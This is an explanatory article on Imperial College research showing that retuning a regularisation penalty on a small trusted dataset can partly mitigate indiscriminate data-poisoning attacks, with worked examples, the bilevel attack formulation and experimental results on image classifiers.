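# Emil Lupu and colleagues on regularisation as a defence against data poisoning

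## The research and the question it set out to answer

Regularisation, which penalises large weights while a machine-learning model trains, can limit the damage from malicious training data if the learner retunes the strength of the penalty on a small set of clean, trusted examples. Earlier studies made regularised models look more fragile than they are because they used the same penalty strength no matter how much of the data the attacker had corrupted.

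Javier Carnerero-Cano, Luis Muñoz-González, Phillippa Spencer and Emil Lupu made this case in three papers between 2020 and 2024. Lupu is Professor of Computer Systems at Imperial College London and leads its Resilient Information Systems Security Group, according to his staff profile, *Professor Emil Lupu*. He and Muñoz-González supervised Carnerero-Cano's doctorate, and the work on regularisation became part of the thesis, *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024). The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), where Spencer worked, funded both the thesis and the papers. Three of the four have since moved. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) lists Carnerero-Cano at IBM Research, Muñoz-González at the University of Alcalá, Spencer at BAE Systems and Lupu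 still at Imperial.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means tampering with part of a model's training data to change what it learns. The attacker only needs to break into a source of that data, not into the model itself.

Suppose a factory trains a model on readings from several hundred temperature sensors to warn of machines about to fail. Someone who takes over a few dozen of the sensors can send false readings, which will influence the model the next time the factory retrains it. An attacker could also compromise many sensors at once. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that buyers of such equipment tend to use only a few suppliers, so many devices share the same vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the others with almost no extra effort. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a similar attack on the systems that detect cyberattacks on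 industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift, and an attacker can use the retraining to teach the detector that corrupted signals are normal.

Attackers can want different things from the tampering:

- An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error on inputs in general. Security researchers also call it an availability attack, since a model that errs everywhere is of no use to anyone.
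- A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs only. In the factory, the model might miss the failure of one particular machine.
- A backdoor attack makes the model misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd but harmless-looking pattern of readings.

The three papers on regularisation test only indiscriminate attacks, which are the easiest to notice. NIST observes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal them, although by then the operator may already have trained or even deployed the poisoned model.

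### Penalties and how to set them

Most of the experiments use logistic regression, a simple classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Inputs with p above one half go into one class and the rest into the other. Training searches for the weights w that minimise a loss L(D, w), which measures how badly the probabilities fit the labels in the training data D.

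Regularisation adds a penalty to that loss. The Imperial papers study two forms:

L2: L(D, w) + (e^λ / 2) × (sum of squared weights)

L1: L(D, w) + e^λ × (sum of absolute weights)

An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights. An L1 penalty sets many of them to exactly zero, so most features have no effect on the model's output, and engineers use it to select the features that matter. The strength of the penalty is e^λ, which is positive for any finite λ. Setting λ to −∞ removes the penalty.

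λ is a hyperparameter, a setting that the learner chooses outside ordinary training. Training cannot choose it, because any penalty makes the fit to the training data worse, and the best-looking λ would always be −∞. The usual remedy is a validation set: the learner holds some data out, trains with several values of λ and keeps the one that does best on the held-out data. Where data are scarce, practitioners use cross-validation. They cut the data into, say, five parts, train on four, score on the fifth, repeat until each part has served once for scoring, and average the scores.

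Cross-validation can fail when an attacker has poisoned the data, because all the parts come from the same pool. The poison then affects the scores too, and the learner may pick the λ that best fits the attacker's data. The Imperial papers therefore assume that the learner holds out a trusted validation set, a small clean dataset used to choose λ. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2020) suggests that having such a set is not unusual in practice, for instance where the owner can vouch for a few data sources or recalibrates the system at set times. In the factory, the set might contain readings from a handful of sensors that an engineer has checked by hand.

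A regularisation penalty might protect against poisoning by making a learning algorithm stable, meaning that its output barely changes when one training sample changes. A poisoner needs a few samples to change the output a lot. All three papers cite *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012), and the two longer ones take their definition of stability from it. Xu and colleagues proved that no algorithm that produces sparse models can be stable, which rules out L1-regularised regression. L2-regularised regression has strong stability properties, but this only suggests that it would resist poisoning, since the definition concerns a single sample and a real attacker may control hundreds. Lupu and colleagues offer no formal stability analysis of their own and rely on experiments.

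### The 2015 result

Lupu and colleagues set out to revise a finding from *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, which Xiao, Biggio and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2015. The paper tested three linear models: LASSO, which uses an L1 penalty; ridge regression, which uses L2; and the elastic net, which combines the two.

The task was to tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones. Xiao and colleagues gathered 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, and described each file by how often 114 keywords occurred in its internal structure. They trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and averaged the results over five random draws.

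Their simulated attacker adds points to the training set, keeps their labels fixed, and adjusts their features one point at a time. For each point, the attacker works out how a small shift in its features would change the trained weights and therefore the model's loss on clean data. The attacker moves the point in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the model, and goes on to the next point, cycling through them until the loss stops changing.

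Adding 75 such points to the 300 genuine files, so that they made up a fifth of the training set, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did only slightly better. A cruder attack, which copied random training points and flipped their labels, did far less harm. It made little difference whether the attacker knew the real training data or only had a similar sample. LASSO's choice of features suffered even sooner than its accuracy, and was almost random with less than 5% poison.

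Xiao and colleagues attributed the weakness of L1 to a tradeoff in sparse models, which are less sensitive to random noise but have some systematic error. The lower sensitivity does not protect against poison, which pushes the model consistently in one direction. The researchers suggested that ridge regression resisted poisoning a little better because it spreads weight more evenly over the features, which reduces the influence of each training point.

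The later dispute depends on how they set the penalty. For each model, they computed solutions over the whole range of penalty strengths and kept the best value. They treat that value as a constant in the attack's equations and do not describe retuning it as the share of poisoned data rises from 0 to 20%.

### Why a fixed penalty can mislead

Call this a fixed-penalty evaluation: a test in which λ stays the same however much of the data the attacker poisons. A small calculation shows what can go wrong with it. Take a model with one weight w, a squared-error loss and an L2 penalty, trained on 100 sensor readings in which x is always 1 or −1 and honest sensors report y = x. The weight that training finds is

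w = mean(xy) / (mean(x²) + e^λ)

On clean data the best penalty is zero, which gives w = 1. Suppose an attacker replaces one reading with x = 1, y = 25. This raises the mean of xy to 1.24, and w rises to 1.24 too. An evaluator who keeps the penalty chosen on the clean data will report a weight 24% too large. A learner with a few trusted readings would see that the model's predictions were too large, set the penalty e^λ to 0.24, and recover w = 1 exactly.

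The example favours the defence because the attacker inflated the weight, which a penalty can undo. If the false reading had been −25, w would have dropped to 0.74 and any penalty would have pushed it further from the truth. The learner's best choice of λ would then have been zero. Whether retuning helps therefore depends on what strong attacks do to the weights of real models, which has to be tested by experiment. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found that poison increased the overall size of the weights in their unregularised models, which is the case where a penalty can help.

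Fixing a large λ in advance doesn't solve the problem either. A strong penalty weakens the attack, but it also keeps the model from fitting clean data well, so the model performs worse even when nobody attacks. In the calculation above, a permanent e^λ of 0.24 would keep w at about 0.81 on clean readings.

A fair test must also let the attacker respond, because a capable attacker who expects the learner to retune will choose poisoning points with that in mind. The Imperial group modelled the two together as a minimax problem, in which the attacker chooses poisoning points to maximise a loss and the learner chooses λ to minimise the same loss.

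### Three versions of the claim

The claim first appeared in the 2020 preprint, whose title states without qualification that regularisation "can mitigate" poisoning attacks. The preprint covered only L2 penalties, in logistic regression and one neural network. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues presented their finding as contrary to that of Xiao and colleagues, which puts it too strongly. The 2015 experiments measured what happens to a model with a fixed penalty, and the later work does not show that those measurements were wrong. Its results challenge only the inference from them to regularisation in general.

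Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) presented a shorter version, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The title is more cautious than the preprint's, with "can help" in place of "can" and an added condition about hyperparameters. The researchers also narrowed the evidence to logistic regression with an L2 penalty. Their list of earlier studies that had ignored the effect of poison on the penalty includes some of the group's own work, a 2017 attack by Muñoz-González, Lupu and others. They concluded that organisations that train on data they cannot fully trust should readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

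*Hyperparameter learning under data poisoning* (Carnerero Cano, Munoz Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), the journal article, is the fullest account of the work. It covers neural networks again, adds L1 penalties, and now mentions the need for a small trusted dataset in its abstract. According to the university's record, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* accepted the article in April 2023, published it online that August, and included it in volume 35, issue 11, in November 2024.

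The preprint's section "L2 Regularisation to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks" was renamed "Regularization to Partially Mitigate Poisoning Attacks" in the article. The introductions of both earlier papers had already used the word "partially", but putting it in the heading made it more prominent. In the article's conclusion, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write that regularisation with a learned λ can "significantly mitigate" indiscriminate attacks. Both "partially" and "significantly" fit their results, because error still rises as the poison accumulates, but by much less than it does with no penalty or with one tuned on clean data.

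## How the attack and the tuning of the penalty are modelled together

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues model the contest between attacker and learner as a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning one that contains another optimisation problem, in this case ordinary training, as a constraint.

### Who chooses what

Consider first a learner whom nobody attacks. For each λ, training on the data D produces weights ŵ. The learner wants the λ whose weights do best on the trusted validation set V:

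(1) choose λ to minimise L(V, ŵ), where ŵ minimises L(D, w) + R(λ, w)

R is the regularisation penalty, which appears in training but not in the validation loss.

Now add an attacker, who puts poisoning points P into the training data and wants to make some objective A as large as possible on a set S of target inputs:

(2) the learner chooses λ to minimise L(V, ŵ), and the attacker chooses P to maximise A(S, ŵ), where ŵ minimises L(D and P together, w) + R(λ, w)

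Neither side sets the weights directly. The attacker can only change the data that go into training, and the learner can only change the penalty. In a targeted attack, S might hold the readings of one particular machine. For an indiscriminate attack, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take the worst case, in which the attacker knows the trusted set and wants the model to do as badly on it as possible. A is then the learner's own validation loss, and the two objectives become one:

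(3) min over λ, max over P, of L(V, ŵ), with ŵ as in (2)

The learner sets λ, even though the papers describe (2) and (3) as the attacker's problem. The attacker chooses only the poisoning points, but knows how the learner tunes λ and can work out how the learner will respond to any given poison. The attacker can also read the trusted set but not alter it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic in most cases for an attacker to know this much.

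Earlier attacks only maximised over P, and some newer work still does. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for instance, includes a poisoning example in which the attacker alters the responses in a regression dataset, and treats its two λ values as fixed and known.

### An example with ten readings

An invented example shows what the extra minimisation does. Nine honest sensors report x = 1, y = 1. The attacker controls a tenth reading with x = 2 and can report any y between −4 and 10. (In the Imperial experiments the attacker fixes the labels and moves the features, but changing y makes the arithmetic easier.) The learner fits y = wx by minimising half the sum of squared errors plus an L2 penalty of strength μ = e^λ, which gives

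w = (9 + 2y) / (13 + μ)

The trusted set is a single reading, (1, 1), so the validation loss is (w − 1)² and the ideal weight is 1.

If the learner leaves μ at 0, the worst reading is y = 10, which raises w to about 2.23 and the loss to 1.51. Evaluating the attack with a fixed penalty would give this loss. But a learner who retunes after the reading arrives can set μ = 16, which brings w back to exactly 1 and cancels the attack.

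An attacker who expects the retuning will not send y = 10. Any y below 2 makes w too small, and the learner's best response is then μ = 0, as in the earlier sensor calculation. The most harmful choice is y = −4, which gives w = 1/13 and a loss of 0.85. Retuning therefore cuts the worst-case loss from 1.51 to 0.85. A tester who retuned the model against y = 10 without letting the attacker adapt would have reported a loss of zero.

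The result changes again if the learner has to choose μ before the attacker picks y. The attacker sends 10 if μ is small and −4 if it is large. Both readings give a loss of 0.87 at μ = 2, and every other μ has a higher worst-case loss. The learner does slightly worse than before because one penalty now has to limit the harm from both readings.

Moving second can never hurt the learner, who could always ignore the poison and use the μ they would have committed to anyway. This gives a general inequality:

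max over P of (min over λ of the loss) ≤ min over λ of (max over P of the loss)

Read from left to right, (3) is the right-hand side of the inequality, where the learner commits to λ and the attacker responds. The left-hand side describes a learner who retunes after the poisoned data arrive. The papers look for a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither the learner nor the attacker can gain by moving alone. If one exists, the two sides of the inequality are equal and it makes no difference who moves first. The ten readings have no saddle point, since 0.85 and 0.87 differ.

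Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that the value of the game generally depends on which side moves first when the loss is neither convex for the minimising side nor concave for the maximising side. They also show that even a function as simple as sin(x + y) has no saddle point. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider both orders realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of poisoning, and report that the order significantly affected their results. In their game, however, the defender chooses the model's weights rather than a penalty.

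### Which way to move the poison

With ten readings, one can find the worst attack by hand. In the journal article's experiments on small greyscale images, the attacker adjusts 350 images at once, or 274,400 pixel values, which is too many to try every combination. The group therefore used hypergradients, which are gradients of the outer objective (here the validation loss) with respect to the poisoning points or λ. These gradients account for how changing the points or λ alters the trained model.

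When training has converged, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero. If the attacker nudges a poisoning point, the weights have to shift until that gradient is zero again, and this condition determines how far they shift. Mathematicians call the underlying result the implicit function theorem. It gives the hypergradient as a product of three factors:

(4) hypergradient = −Cᵀ H⁻¹ g

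- g is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights.
- H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.
- C records how the gradient of the training loss changes when a poisoning point moves. To get the hypergradient for λ, the learner replaces C with the corresponding derivative for λ.

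In the example, H is 13 + μ, and (4) reduces to 4(w − 1)/(13 + μ). At y = 10 and μ = 0 this is 0.38, so the attacker would gain about 0.038 by raising y another 0.1, if the limits allowed it.

Equation (4) also gives a reason to expect an L2 penalty to weaken attacks. The second derivative of (e^λ / 2)w² is e^λ, so the penalty adds e^λ to every curvature of the training loss. This weakens the poison most in the directions where a few bad points would otherwise move the weights furthest. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, the data barely constrain the weights. The inverse of the curvature is 100, so a slight push from the poison moves the weights a long way. With e^λ = 1, the curvature becomes 1.01 and the inverse drops to about 0.99. In a direction with a curvature of 10, the same penalty only lowers the inverse from 0.1 to 0.091.

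The argument covers only small movements of the poison and treats g and C as constant, although both change as the penalty moves the weights. Lower sensitivity doesn't guarantee a lower loss. In the example, raising μ from 0 to 16 cuts the effect of y on w by more than half, but if the attacker has sent −4, the loss rises from 0.85 to 0.93. The argument also doesn't apply to L1, so any protection from L1 needs another explanation. The absolute value of a weight is a straight line on each side of zero, so an L1 penalty adds no curvature there, and at zero it has a kink where the derivatives in (4) do not exist.

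### Differentiating back through training

Computing (4) directly takes a lot of time and memory. For a model with d weights, the Hessian has d² entries, and the time to invert it grows as d³. The largest neural network in the journal article has 198,785 weights, so its Hessian would have about 39.5 billion entries and take up about 158 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The group worked on two graphics cards with 11 gigabytes each.

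One can avoid inverting H by solving a linear system with conjugate gradient, an iterative method that never needs the full matrix. But equation (4) holds only once training has converged, so the attacker would have to train the model to convergence after every adjustment of the poison. The equation also fails if the loss is completely flat in some direction, because H then has no inverse.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used reverse-mode differentiation (RMD), which does not require convergence. It treats training as a sequence of T steps, each of which moves the weights by a step size η against the gradient of the training loss. The computer runs the T steps forward and sets a vector v equal to g, the gradient of the validation loss at the final weights. It then goes back through the steps from last to first. At each one it

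1. adds −η Cᵀ v to the hypergradient for the poison;
2. does the same for λ, with λ's own version of C;
3. replaces v with v − η H v, which carries the effect back through one more step of training.

Software can compute products such as H v without ever forming H, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient.

Lupu and Muñoz-González had already used this approach for poisoning. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) presented the first poisoning attack that could target neural networks without using a simpler model as a stand-in. With 15% of the training data under the attacker's control, it raised the error on a spam-filtering task to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a small neural network. The method saved memory by undoing the training updates one at a time to recover the weights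 from each step, instead of storing them all. This is possible when training can be traced backwards exactly, as with gradient descent at a constant step size. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes back-gradient descent as the technique that adapted bilevel poisoning to deep networks.

The 2017 researchers borrowed the technique from work on tuning hyperparameters, though they did not tune any themselves. The later papers use it for both the attack and the tuning, so the attacker and the learner can use the same backward pass.

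The journal article compares the computational complexity of four ways to compute a hypergradient. In the table, N is the number of poisoned features plus the number of hyperparameters, T_conv is the number of steps training needs to converge, and κ is the condition number of the Hessian, which is large when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The entries are growth rates, without constant factors.

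| Method | Time | Memory | Must training converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | d³ | d² | Yes |
| Conjugate gradient | (T_conv + √κ) × d | N + d | Yes |
| Reverse-mode differentiation | T × d | N + T × d | No |
| Forward-mode differentiation | N × T × d | N × d | No |

Forward-mode differentiation computes the same derivatives as RMD during training, so it needs no backward pass, but it has to track every poisoned feature separately. That would suit a learner with only one λ to tune, but it is impractical with 274,400 pixels to adjust as well. RMD's weakness is its memory use, at least in the version that stores every step. For the largest network, storing 800 steps takes about 159 million numbers, or 0.6 gigabytes, which is manageable but would not be for a very large model.

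The choice of T matters too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn that a small T can give a poor approximation, and that a large one risks overfitting the validation set. For a direction with constant curvature h, T steps replace the inverse 1/h in (4) with

(1 − (1 − ηh)^T) / h

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the group used η = 0.1 and T = 140. The sensitivity in a direction with curvature 0.01 is then about 13, not 100. This isn't necessarily an error, because they trained the model under test with the same step size and number of steps, so it also stops long before it settles in such a flat direction. But stopping early already provides some of the protection that appears in (4) as the effect of the penalty. With e^λ = 1, sensitivity in this direction would fall from 13 to 0.99, rather than from 100.

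There is now a better way to compute hypergradients. In *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) list memory use and the bias from short training runs as the main drawbacks of differentiating through the training steps. They return to the implicit formula and approximate the curvature one network layer at a time, so that inverting it takes little computation. Their method consistently outperformed differentiating through the steps on models up to the size of the language model BERT. Someone who repeated the Imperial tests today could probably mount a stronger attack on larger networks.

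### Updating both sides, and where the search can stop

The search starts with copies of randomly chosen training points. The attacker flips their labels, which then stay fixed, and substitutes them for clean points. In each round, the computer trains the model for T steps, obtains both hypergradients by RMD, and makes two updates:

poison ← project(poison + α × hypergradient for the poison)

λ ← project(λ − α × hypergradient for λ)

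The signs differ because the attacker wants a higher validation loss and the learner a lower one. α is a step size. Projection moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest limit, so a pixel, for example, stays between black and white.

The 2020 preprint repeatedly updates the poison, retrains the model, and then updates λ in response. The journal version computes both hypergradients from one training run, which saves computation. After 120 to 180 rounds, depending on the dataset and model, it freezes the current batch of poisoning points, resets λ and starts on the next batch.

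This method is not guaranteed to find the worst attack or the best λ. The bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and it is usually non-convex even when training is convex. The group claims only local solutions, and even those are not guaranteed, because Jin and colleagues show that this kind of simultaneous descent and ascent can cycle or settle at a point that is not a local solution for either order of moves.

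In the example with ten readings, the result of the search can depend on where it starts. If it starts with a penalty close to zero and y = 3, w is a little above 1. The attacker's gradient then pushes y up, the learner's pushes μ up, and with small enough steps the search stops at w = 1, where the loss is zero. Both gradients are zero there, so the search never reaches y = −4. If it starts with y = 1 instead, the same procedure ends at y = −4 with a loss of 0.85. A tester who ran only the first search would wrongly conclude that retuning defeats the attack completely.

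Restarting the search from several points reduces this risk. In the 2020 preprint, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues restarted searches that got stuck, but only when λ was fixed or the data were clean. They left restarts for the joint problem to future work. This could have made the fixed-penalty attacks stronger relative to the attack on the retuned model, and so made retuning look more effective than it is, although the researchers say the restarts were not crucial to their results. Freezing each batch may also weaken the attack, since earlier points are not adjusted when later ones are added. Errors in the search for λ have the opposite effect, because a learner with a poor penalty will look more vulnerable than one with the best penalty.

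## What the experiments tested and found

### One poisoning point in two dimensions

In the simplest experiment, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues sampled 16 training points for each of two classes from bell-shaped distributions, one centred three units to the left of the origin and the other three units to the right. The attacker added one point with the wrong label and could place it anywhere in a square extending 9.5 units from the origin in each direction. Another 64 clean points formed the trusted set.

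Without a penalty, this one point swings the line between the two classes far from its position on clean data. With an L2 penalty of strength e^λ = 20 (λ ≈ 3), the line shifts only slightly. For each position of the poisoning point, the researchers also tried values of λ from −8 to 6 (strengths from about 0.0003 to 400) and kept the one with the lowest error on the trusted set. The best λ was largest where the point would do the most harm to a model with no penalty, so no single λ suits every position.

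The penalty helps by reducing the poisoning point's influence on the weights relative to the other points. Shrinking a model does not in itself change its decisions, because halving all the weights and the constant b leaves the line between the classes where it was. But in logistic regression, each training point influences the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the predicted probability. If the weights are large, a well-fitted point might have a gap of 0.01 and a mislabelled one a gap of 0.99, so the mislabelled point has 99 times as much influence for features of the same size. A very strong penalty keeps every probability close to one half, which gives the poisoning point about the same influence as each of the 32 clean points. In this limit, even a poisoning point in the corner of the square can turn the direction of the weights by only about six degrees.

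The map takes the position of the poisoning point as given. In the experiments on images, the attacker also adapts to the learner's tuning.

### Tests with 512 training points

The 2020 preprint used 512 training points and 171 trusted ones. The attacker replaced up to 85 (16.6%) of the training points. L2 regularisation partially mitigated the attacks.

For the 2021 workshop paper, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues kept the same design and tested logistic regression on three two-class tasks: handwritten 0s and 8s from the MNIST dataset, T-shirts and pullovers from Fashion-MNIST, and dogs and fish from ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier's input was not pixels but 2,048 numbers that a network called Inception-v3 had computed from each photograph. The attacker changed those numbers directly, without having to find a photograph that would produce them.

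Under poisoning, error rose sharply with a very small penalty and with λ_CLEAN, the value that cross-validation picks on clean data. Error rose much less with λ_RMD, the value learned on the trusted set during the attack, and without poison the classifier did as well with λ_RMD as with λ_CLEAN. The researchers also plotted the distribution of the weights, which were closer to zero with λ_RMD than with no penalty. When 16.6% of the data was poisoned, the weights with λ_RMD were closer still to zero because the learned penalty had grown.

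### The journal experiments

The experiments in the journal article use about ten times as much training data and twice the maximum share of poisoned data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and small neural networks with two hidden layers, using both L2 and L1 penalties.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 0s and 8s | Trousers and pullovers | Airplanes and frogs |
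| Training points | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Trusted points | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Test points | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Features per image | 784 | 784 | 3,072 |
| Parameters in the neural network | 25,393 | 25,393 | 198,785 |
| Large fixed L2 strength, logistic regression | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Large fixed L2 strength, neural network | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Large fixed L1 strength, logistic regression | 50 | 25 | 100 |
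| Large fixed L1 strength, neural network | 50 | 10 | 25 |

The attacker replaces between 0 and 1,750 training points, or up to 35%, in batches of 350. On CIFAR-10, a batch contains more than a million adjustable values. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the data into training, trusted and test sets.

The researchers compared four penalty settings, which were no penalty, a large fixed value, λ_CLEAN and λ_RMD. They left λ_CLEAN out of the neural-network tests because cross-validation would have taken too much computation. They built a separate attack for each setting. If they had reused one set of poisoning points, a model might have looked robust only because the attacker had designed the poison for a different model.

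Lupu and colleagues plotted the test errors as curves and gave no error rates in the text, so the results below are mostly comparisons without exact figures.

The experiments compared models trained with no penalty and with a large fixed penalty, to show what a strong penalty does when nobody tunes it. In logistic regression, poisoning raised error steeply with no penalty and only moderately with a large one. But the strongly penalised model had a higher error on clean data, especially on CIFAR-10.

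The attacks were very effective both with no penalty and with λ_CLEAN. Ordinary tuning gave little protection, presumably because clean images of such easily separated classes need only a weak penalty. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe the λ_CLEAN setting as similar to the one Xiao and colleagues used in 2015, and it led to a similarly pessimistic result.

The comparison between λ_CLEAN and λ_RMD is the most important one for the group's argument. With λ_RMD, error rose only moderately, and at high levels of poisoning it was close to the error with a large fixed penalty. On clean data, the learned penalty reduced accuracy little or not at all.

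The two settings differ in at least two ways. λ_RMD changes as the poison accumulates, and the learner chooses it on a trusted set instead of by cross-validation. How the learner chooses the value seems to matter little without an attack, since the 2021 classifiers did equally well with either value on clean data. Most of the gap under attack therefore probably comes from retuning. The experiments do not show whether retuning would work without trusted data. That would require a fifth setting, in which the learner reruns cross-validation on the poisoned training set. The researchers expect this to give less protection, but they did not test it.

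### Other uses for the trusted data

The learner with λ_RMD uses a trusted set of 500 or 1,000 clean images that the learner with no penalty does not. Comparing the two therefore shows the combined effect of the penalty and the trusted set, but not whether tuning a penalty is the best use of that set.

A learner could instead add the trusted images to the training data, use them to find and remove suspicious points, or train on them alone. Training on them alone is a serious alternative in these experiments, because telling a 0 from an 8 does not take thousands of examples. In the design with 512 training points, the trusted set was a third the size of the training set and twice the size of the largest batch of poison. Neither the workshop paper nor the journal article reports how well a model trained only on the trusted set would have done.

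Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised methods could use the trusted data differently, such as data hypercleaning, which learns how much weight to give each training point. Their aim was to show that a standard technique can reduce the damage, not to design a dedicated defence. The experiments support that modest claim, but an engineer deciding how to use 500 trusted images would need a comparison with the alternatives.

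### How the learned penalty changes

In the 2020 and 2021 tests, λ rose as the attacker added poison. The journal experiments used more poison, up to 35%, and λ rose and then levelled off. Because the penalty's strength is e^λ, raising λ by 1 makes the penalty about 2.7 times as strong.

Poison made the weights grow in models with no penalty, and the stronger penalty counteracted that growth. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude from the levelling off that the penalty can compensate for the poison only up to a point. The test errors fit this conclusion, since they still rise under attack even when the learner retunes. A stronger penalty also suppresses the useful part of the weights, so strengthening it eventually stops helping the learner.

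L1 penalties reduced the damage about as much as L2 penalties did. This seems to conflict with the idea that regularisation works by making the learning algorithm stable, since Xu and colleagues had proved that sparse algorithms cannot be stable in the formal sense. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues credit the trusted set, which lets the learner pick a suitable strength for either penalty. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, because an algorithm can fail the formal definition on a few unfavourable datasets and still hold up well on images of trousers and pullovers. But the L1 results suggest that formal stability is a poor guide to which penalty will resist poisoning in practice.

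### Neural networks and their layers

A neural network is harder to attack than logistic regression because its trained weights depend on the random weights it starts from. Poisoning points that work well against one set of starting weights may fail against another. The researchers therefore drew new starting weights each time they updated the poisoning points, so that the attack would work against many versions of the network.

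The neural networks showed the same overall pattern as logistic regression, but regularisation made a bigger difference. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute this to their greater flexibility, which gives an attacker more ways to change the boundary between the classes. On clean data, the networks with λ_RMD had a lower error than those with either no penalty or a large one. Under heavy poisoning, they did slightly worse than the networks with a large fixed penalty. A learner free to choose any λ could have chosen that penalty too, so the researchers attribute the gap to the search, which can stop at a λ that is not the best one.

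They also tried giving each layer its own λ. It rose faster in the second hidden layer and the output layer than in the first hidden layer. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first layer's λ began to rise faster once poison passed 20% of the data, and under the strongest attacks the effect looked more even across the network. The researchers suggest that later layers may be more vulnerable to poisoning.

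This is weak evidence about where the attack does its damage. The layers differ greatly in size. In the smaller network, the first hidden layer has 25,120 of the 25,393 parameters and the output layer has nine. The networks also use leaky ReLU units, whose output doubles when their input doubles, so doubling the weights and biases in one layer and halving the weights in the next leaves the predictions unchanged. If an L2 penalty applies only to the weights and training runs to convergence, then only the product of the layers' penalty strengths affects what the network learns. Strengths of 1, 4 and 16 would allow the same solutions as 4, 4 and 4.

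Training in these experiments stopped after 700 or 800 steps, so how the penalty was split between layers could still have had some effect. But test errors were very similar with one λ for the whole network and with one for each layer. Although the journal article's introduction suggests that separate penalties can help against poisoning, on these results an engineer could use a single λ and lose almost no accuracy.

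### A larger trusted set does not always help

One would expect more trusted data to help the learner. To check, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set for logistic regression while keeping the training and test sets the same size. They measured the benefit of regularisation as the relative decrease in test error:

(error with no penalty − error with λ_RMD) / error with no penalty

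If the error fell from 20% to 8%, for example, the relative decrease would be 0.6.

With no regularisation penalty, a larger trusted set made the attack more effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and made little difference on Fashion-MNIST. The learner gains nothing from the trusted set in this case, but the attacker uses it to design the poison. A larger set helps the attacker find poison that works more generally, whereas poison designed on a small set can do great harm on those images but less on new ones.

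With λ_RMD, both the attacker and the learner use the trusted set. For both L1 and L2 regularisation, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but a higher one on CIFAR-10. Regularisation reduced the error at every set size tested, most clearly against strong attacks.

These results depend on the worst-case assumption that the attacker can read the trusted set. The experiments did not cover a learner who keeps that set secret. In that case, collecting more trusted readings lets the learner choose λ more accurately without giving the attacker extra information, so the results do not mean that a factory should check fewer sensors by hand.

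### Which features the model relies on

Xiao and colleagues had found that poisoning could make LASSO's choice of features almost random, so the Imperial group also measured how much it changed which features mattered most to their classifiers. For each model, they compared the k features with the largest absolute weights after training on clean data with those after training on poisoned data.

Simply counting the shared features would be misleading, because two random sets also overlap. On CIFAR-10, two random choices of 800 features out of 3,072 would share about 208. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed an index that corrects for this. If there are d features in total and the two sets share r of them, the index is

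I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

The term k²/d is the overlap expected by chance. Identical sets score 1, random sets score about 0, and sets that overlap less than expected by chance score below 0. If poison leaves 44 of the top 80 MNIST pixels in place, the sets share 55% of their features, but about eight matches would be expected by chance, so the index is 0.50.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculated the index for three values of k on each dataset, from 20 to 80 on MNIST and from 200 to 800 on CIFAR-10. The index fell in every case as the share of poisoned data grew. The attacker aimed only to raise the model's error, but did so partly by making the model rely on less relevant features. Regularised models kept more of their original features than models with no penalty. With a large fixed penalty, L2 preserved these features better than L1.

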